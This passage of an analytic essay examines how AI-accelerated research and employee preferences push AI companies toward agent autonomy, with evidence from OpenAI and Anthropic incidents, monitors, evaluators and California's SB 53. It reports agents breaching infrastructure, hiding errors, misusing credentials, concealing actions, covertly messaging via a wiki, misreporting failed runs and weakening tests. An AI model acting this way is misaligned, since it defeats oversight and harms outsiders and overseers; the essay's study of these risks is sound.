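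Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without more people or training compute. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, because good ideas become harder or easier to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search. If *a* is the strength of the direct effect and *b* that of the effect through AI, acceleration sustains itself when

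*a* + *b* > 1

For the loop to speed itself up, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. In older industries, *a* alone is well below 1. If *a* were 0.4 for AI, for example, *b* would have to exceed 0.6.

By the paper's rough calibration, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of engineers' uplift suggested that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would make the loop real but too weak to sustain itself. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a factor of 4, and a 9% gain to a factor of 2.4.

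The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment, and relies on the kind of reports that trials have found to be inflated. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over the period since the first agents may understate the current gain. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

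METR's figure of 1.9 cannot settle the question either. It compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, and both a steady push and a strengthening loop would make the second slope steeper. A strengthening loop would also make a third slope steeper still. Cotra and Mowshowitz both describe naive extrapolations in which compounding leads to extremely capable or self-improving AI in about a year, but these assume the continued steepening that a third slope would have to show.

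OpenAI's spending on agents is one sign that new models quickly change research. Spending for the median researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input, and OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of the resulting progress like METR's.

The most likely limit on the loop is computing power. If agents propose ten times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, the rest have to wait. How much this matters depends on how easily more research effort can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on four AI developers, but their data end in 2024, before agents did much of the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams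 Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

Better models also bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers drive this second loop, so if it contributes more to progress than the agents' research does, a company that wants to move fast has good reason to train for what customers want, even where its own engineers would prefer something else.

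Whether AI research can be fully automated is a separate question from whether it speeds up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that full automation isn't possible yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But progress can accelerate a great deal while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues also show that even fully automated research could slow down if ideas became hard enough to find.

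### What faster research means for autonomy

A faster loop gives a company more rounds of selection in a year. Suppose that employees' preferences lead it, in each round, to choose a model that interrupts people 10% less than the last one. Two rounds a year would reduce interruptions by 19%, and four would reduce them by 34%. A company that chose models for being easy to supervise would also reach its goal sooner, so speed by itself favors neither autonomy nor ease of supervision.

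Even so, Amdahl's law gives one reason to expect a push toward autonomy. Once AI has reduced the 40-hour week to 19 hours, the 16 hours it did not speed up make up 84% of the time. Doubling coding speed again would save only an hour and a half, while cutting the other work by a quarter would save four hours. Part of that other work is supervision, so each round of faster coding adds to the incentive described in premise 2. The company could save the same four hours either by using agents that people can check more quickly or by letting agents work unchecked.

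Autonomy is also easier to measure than the quality of human supervision. A training team can count finished tasks and interruptions automatically, but finding out whether a person understood what an agent did takes more effort. If AI speeds up research most where success is easy to score, interruptions may fall faster than supervision improves, even at a company that cares equally about both.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this by turning supervision into a well-specified problem. Anthropic did so in its April 2026 experiment. Agents did better than human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, at least among smaller models.

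The acceleration so far also happened under human supervision. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR's main estimate is right, a developer can roughly double its pace without fully delegating the work to AI. It could spend some of the time it saves on closer supervision and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.

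How a company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety would help show which it is pursuing. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

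## What restrains autonomy inside the companies

A developer that doubles its pace with agents under human supervision can still choose to keep that supervision, and it has reason to, because agents do some work badly and sometimes damage the company's own systems. Managers and outsiders can also refuse to give agents more autonomy, and safety rules can limit it. Premise 2 would be false if these restraints made employees want less autonomy, but most of the argument would still hold if they only delayed autonomy or moved the effort to another task or model.

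### Work that fails the standard for employees

Epoch AI, whose automation levels Anthropic uses, tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch could hand a task over to a model that met all of them, but it would have rejected or sent back every piece of work from these two.

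*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capabilities. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so an agent that falls short of an employee can still do work that a company would otherwise pay a contractor for.

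A model's average score is a poor predictor of how soon people can stop correcting its work. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Criteria met on average | Tasks that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real criteria are not independent, and some matter more than others, but the example shows how scores can rise for a long time while people still have to fix nearly everything. The need for fixing can then fall quickly, so poor work may look like a lasting barrier until shortly before it disappears.

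One such barrier has already gone at Epoch, which dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, and its staff seem to have been waiting only for charts that were good enough. Poor work therefore slows the change described in premise 1 without reducing the wish to delegate.

It also affects which tasks are delegated. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgment. AI developers have a lot of coding to delegate, so their agents may be less constrained than Epoch's scores suggest.

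Some poor work is hard to spot, so it does not restrain the push toward autonomy. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An engineer who skimmed the result would have had no complaint. The models in the November test also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its own work.

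### Where Anthropic's managers draw the line

Managers can withhold autonomy even from agents that work well. Katelyn Lesse leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, which had about 200 people in the summer of 2026 and looks after core services, developer tools and product infrastructure. She told a conference in October 2026 that Claude writes all of the team's code. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), Anthropic already lets agents repair tests without human intervention, but is still considering how to let them change the codebase directly, which it would do gradually. Lesse said that engineering managers remained very cautious about this step, but that the boundary was moving.

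Permission to repair tests gives agents some indirect influence over code that people still control, because people rely partly on tests to decide whether code is safe to merge. An agent can repair a failing test by correcting a mistake in it or by making it easier to pass. If it does the latter, a bug stays in the code, and the engineer who approves the next change sees only that the tests passed.

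Teams within the company also differ in which changes need human approval. On the Claude Code team, some changes already need none. One likely reason for the difference is that a fault in the core services could interrupt many products at once.

Lesse gave an example of what people do when they no longer write the code. The team moved a large codebase from the programming language Python to another, Rust. Engineers designed the checks to confirm that the result met expectations, while agents built and monitored the components and did much of the detailed checking. A migration suits this arrangement unusually well because the old program shows how the new one should behave. A new service has no old program to compare against, and deciding what counts as correct may be most of the work.

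Managers' caution thus slows the largest handovers and moves human effort toward verification. It doesn't appear to reduce their wish to delegate, since they are also working out how to delegate more. Their caution also depends on having enough people who can judge an agent's work. Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and 2026, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic says it now puts more weight on independence and judgment in hiring. That suits a team whose job is to design and verify, but it leaves fewer positions where beginners can learn those skills.

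### Incidents in staff use and in training

Damage should be a stronger deterrent than mediocre work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Many of the cases involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing, not the coding agents that employees use in their work.

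This matters for premise 2. When an engineer's agent deletes a colleague's files, both of them have a personal reason to want limits. A model's misbehavior during an automated test may not interrupt anyone's work, and the people who learn of it are more likely to be responsible for safety than to hand tasks to agents.

| Where the agents were working | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
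| Limited staff use of a long-running model | New kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed | Paused access and built new tests |
| An internal evaluation | Agents breached parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Paused some training and tightened its research environments |
| Training and evaluation of unreleased models | Models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online | Published six cases in September |

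The trial with staff comes closest to the situation premise 2 describes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a long-running model solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. After pausing access, OpenAI used the failures to design new evaluations and improve the model's alignment over long tasks, rather than abandon long unsupervised runs.

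Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* sorts the six cases in the last row by type. They also included communication between environments. These cases may not have annoyed any employees. They are more relevant to premise 3, because they show what a model may do during training to finish a task, and that behavior may carry over into a later product.

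OpenAI has a separate monitor for the agents that its staff do use. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews tens of millions of interactions and flags actions that depart from the user's intent or break internal policies. The monitor restrains individual actions, but like automatic permission checks, it also does some of the watching that an engineer would otherwise do, which makes it easier to leave agents alone.

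Harm leads to a demand for limits only if someone notices it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. The catalogue can't show how common such behavior is, and it leaves out every case in which the concealment worked.

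OpenAI's disclosures suggest that a company can be slow to discover incidents even when it is looking for them. The four incidents it published in October involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Much of the harm in such cases falls on outsiders who neither use the agent nor decide how much freedom it has, so employees and customers may both keep wanting more autonomy.

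### The July 2026 shutdown and training pause

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers, the isolated environments in which models run code, for training. The company later restored the service with significant new restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. The computing power going into reinforcement learning fell sharply.

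OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it hardened its research environments, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more systems. Some research workloads resumed under stronger controls, while others remained paused. Some RL experiments with Astra-class models continued between July 20 and August 6, but most of them, measured by the chips they used, tested the new safety and security measures.

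OpenAI's safety framework led to a second restriction on August 7. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so the company let researchers run it only in higher-security environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra, and it was doing so by September 7, according to Fortune (2026).

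These events are the best evidence that harm and safety rules can override the wish for speed. OpenAI interrupted the training of models it planned to sell, although no law yet required it to. The company says it now demands stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, which could change what training rewards and so affect premise 3. The effect on premise 4 was a delay of weeks.

These rules need people to enforce them. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, mentions concern that this would weaken oversight as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. People who also have other goals will find it harder to delay a model than people whose only job is to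 look for danger, though the new groups may apply the framework just as strictly.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI reported that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after August 7. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply how large the two groups were. If *A* is the earlier allocation to Astra and *O* the allocation to other models, then

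0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. With the earlier total set at 100, the change looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra lost more than half of its computing power, but the RL workloads in the analysis lost only about 2% of theirs. OpenAI interprets this as researchers substituting other work, which it says matches accounts from researchers who found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The company expects future controls to lead to similar substitution, because computing power is still valuable when one use of it is blocked.

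The July shutdown had a different effect because it closed a service that much of the training depended on. Teams could not avoid it by switching models, and RL compute dropped. The August rule applied to only one class of models, so teams moved their work to others. A restraint seems to slow a company less when it leaves more alternatives open, and even a strict rule can have little effect on the overall pace if it is narrow. Amodei has proposed a mandatory wait before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. That rule would be narrow, because researchers could keep using the models they already had.

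The August rule reduced whatever danger came from Astra's own abilities, because work moved to less capable models. But it did little, at least that week, to address the concern in premise 6, that each round of models speeds up the next. It also would not affect premise 3 if teams trained the other models on the same kinds of exercise with the same scoring.

The figures are somewhat uncertain because they cover a single week and the July measures had already disturbed Astra's allocation before it fell. Most of Astra's computing power before August 7 had gone to safety tests, so some of the drop may reflect the end of those tests. The real slowdown may also have been larger than 2%, since computing power spent on experiments with an older model may teach researchers much less about the newest one.

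### How a safer model invites more delegation

Companies can also build restraint into a model and then present it as a reason to delegate more. In its release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model has become better at understanding what users intend and at restraining itself, so they can hand tasks to it with more confidence. To test this, OpenAI built a new evaluation modeled on the Hugging Face incident, a serious failure of autonomous agents. Within about two months of the incident, that evaluation had become part of the company's case for trusting its new model.

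OpenAI reports evidence for that claim. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the data used in early training to how it grades models during RL. Because the tasks came from inside the company, the result is relevant to the agents that staff use, although actions in a simulation cannot cause real damage.

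A lower rate of misbehavior doesn't necessarily mean less misbehavior in total. If employees responded by giving Astra twice as many tasks, the number of flagged actions would return to its previous level.

The halved rate may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. According to Fortune, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior than before. If the flags depended on that reasoning, the rate could have fallen partly because misbehavior was harder to recognize. Better behavior would give OpenAI a reason to monitor the model less, even though it needs closer monitoring because its reasoning reveals less.

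### Whether experience makes employees more careful

People who work with agents every day see more of their errors than anyone else. Employees may demand limits on agents because they suffer the consequences of these errors, but familiarity could also lead them to accept risks that would alarm a newcomer.

OpenAI's trial with the long-running model supports the first account, since internal use led the company to pause access. The Claude Code team's practice of quickly withdrawing features that turn out badly, which Wolff describes in *Engineering at AI Speed*, also supports it. But withdrawing a feature corrects one mistake without committing the team to less autonomy, and being able to undo decisions easily makes people more willing to take risky ones.

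The evidence that tolerance grows is broader. Experienced Claude Code users approve all actions automatically about twice as often as newcomers, and the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Confidence in automated checks is further evidence. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), Boris Cherny says that with several Claude agents reviewing Anthropic's code together, "we catch pretty much every bug". He would have much the same impression if the agents were missing a few serious bugs.

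Experienced users also interrupt their agents more often than newcomers do, so they are tolerant but still attentive. Their judgment is probably good for common errors, which they have seen many times, but is much less reliable for rare ones.

Suppose an agent causes serious damage once in every 5,000 sessions. An engineer who has run 300 sessions has a 94% chance of never having seen it happen, and will reasonably feel that the agent is safe. A company with 1,000 such engineers will have had about 60 cases. So both accounts can be true of the same company, with most employees growing more relaxed while those who see all the incident reports grow more worried.

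That would explain why the firmest limits of 2026 came from company decisions and not from widespread objections among the people using the agents. It also means employees' preferences can keep pushing toward autonomy after serious incidents, unless the company tells them about cases they did not witness. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process at OpenAI for reporting safety issues internally. Such a process could help inform employees if ordinary engineers, and not only safety staff, learn what others have reported.

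A company could find out which effect is stronger by comparing teams whose work an agent has damaged with similar teams that had no accident. It would check whether the affected teams restrict their agents more, and whether the difference is still there six months later. A difference that fades within weeks would mean that harm only slows the demand for autonomy.

### Outside checks

Outsiders can restrain a company only if they know what its agents are doing. OpenAI acknowledged one incident, in which agents had used a German wiki as a message board, only after a report exposed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI also said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already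 shared. It then wrote a disclosure framework. The six cases it disclosed in September were the first reports under that framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what falls within it.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things it has not published. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

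These arrangements let evaluators see internal use but not stop it. The evaluators' influence depends on whether executives, investors or lawmakers respond to their reports. A favorable report could even make more autonomy acceptable to managers who had been holding back. For the argument about employees, evaluators would help most by recording how staff supervise agents in practice, since the companies' own figures on this are hard to check.

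California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that apply to AI models before release. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that violates its framework can face civil penalties.

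SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes another employee's experiment or weakens a test does far less harm than that. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep control of their most dangerous systems, but lets them decide how much everyday work their employees may hand over to agents.
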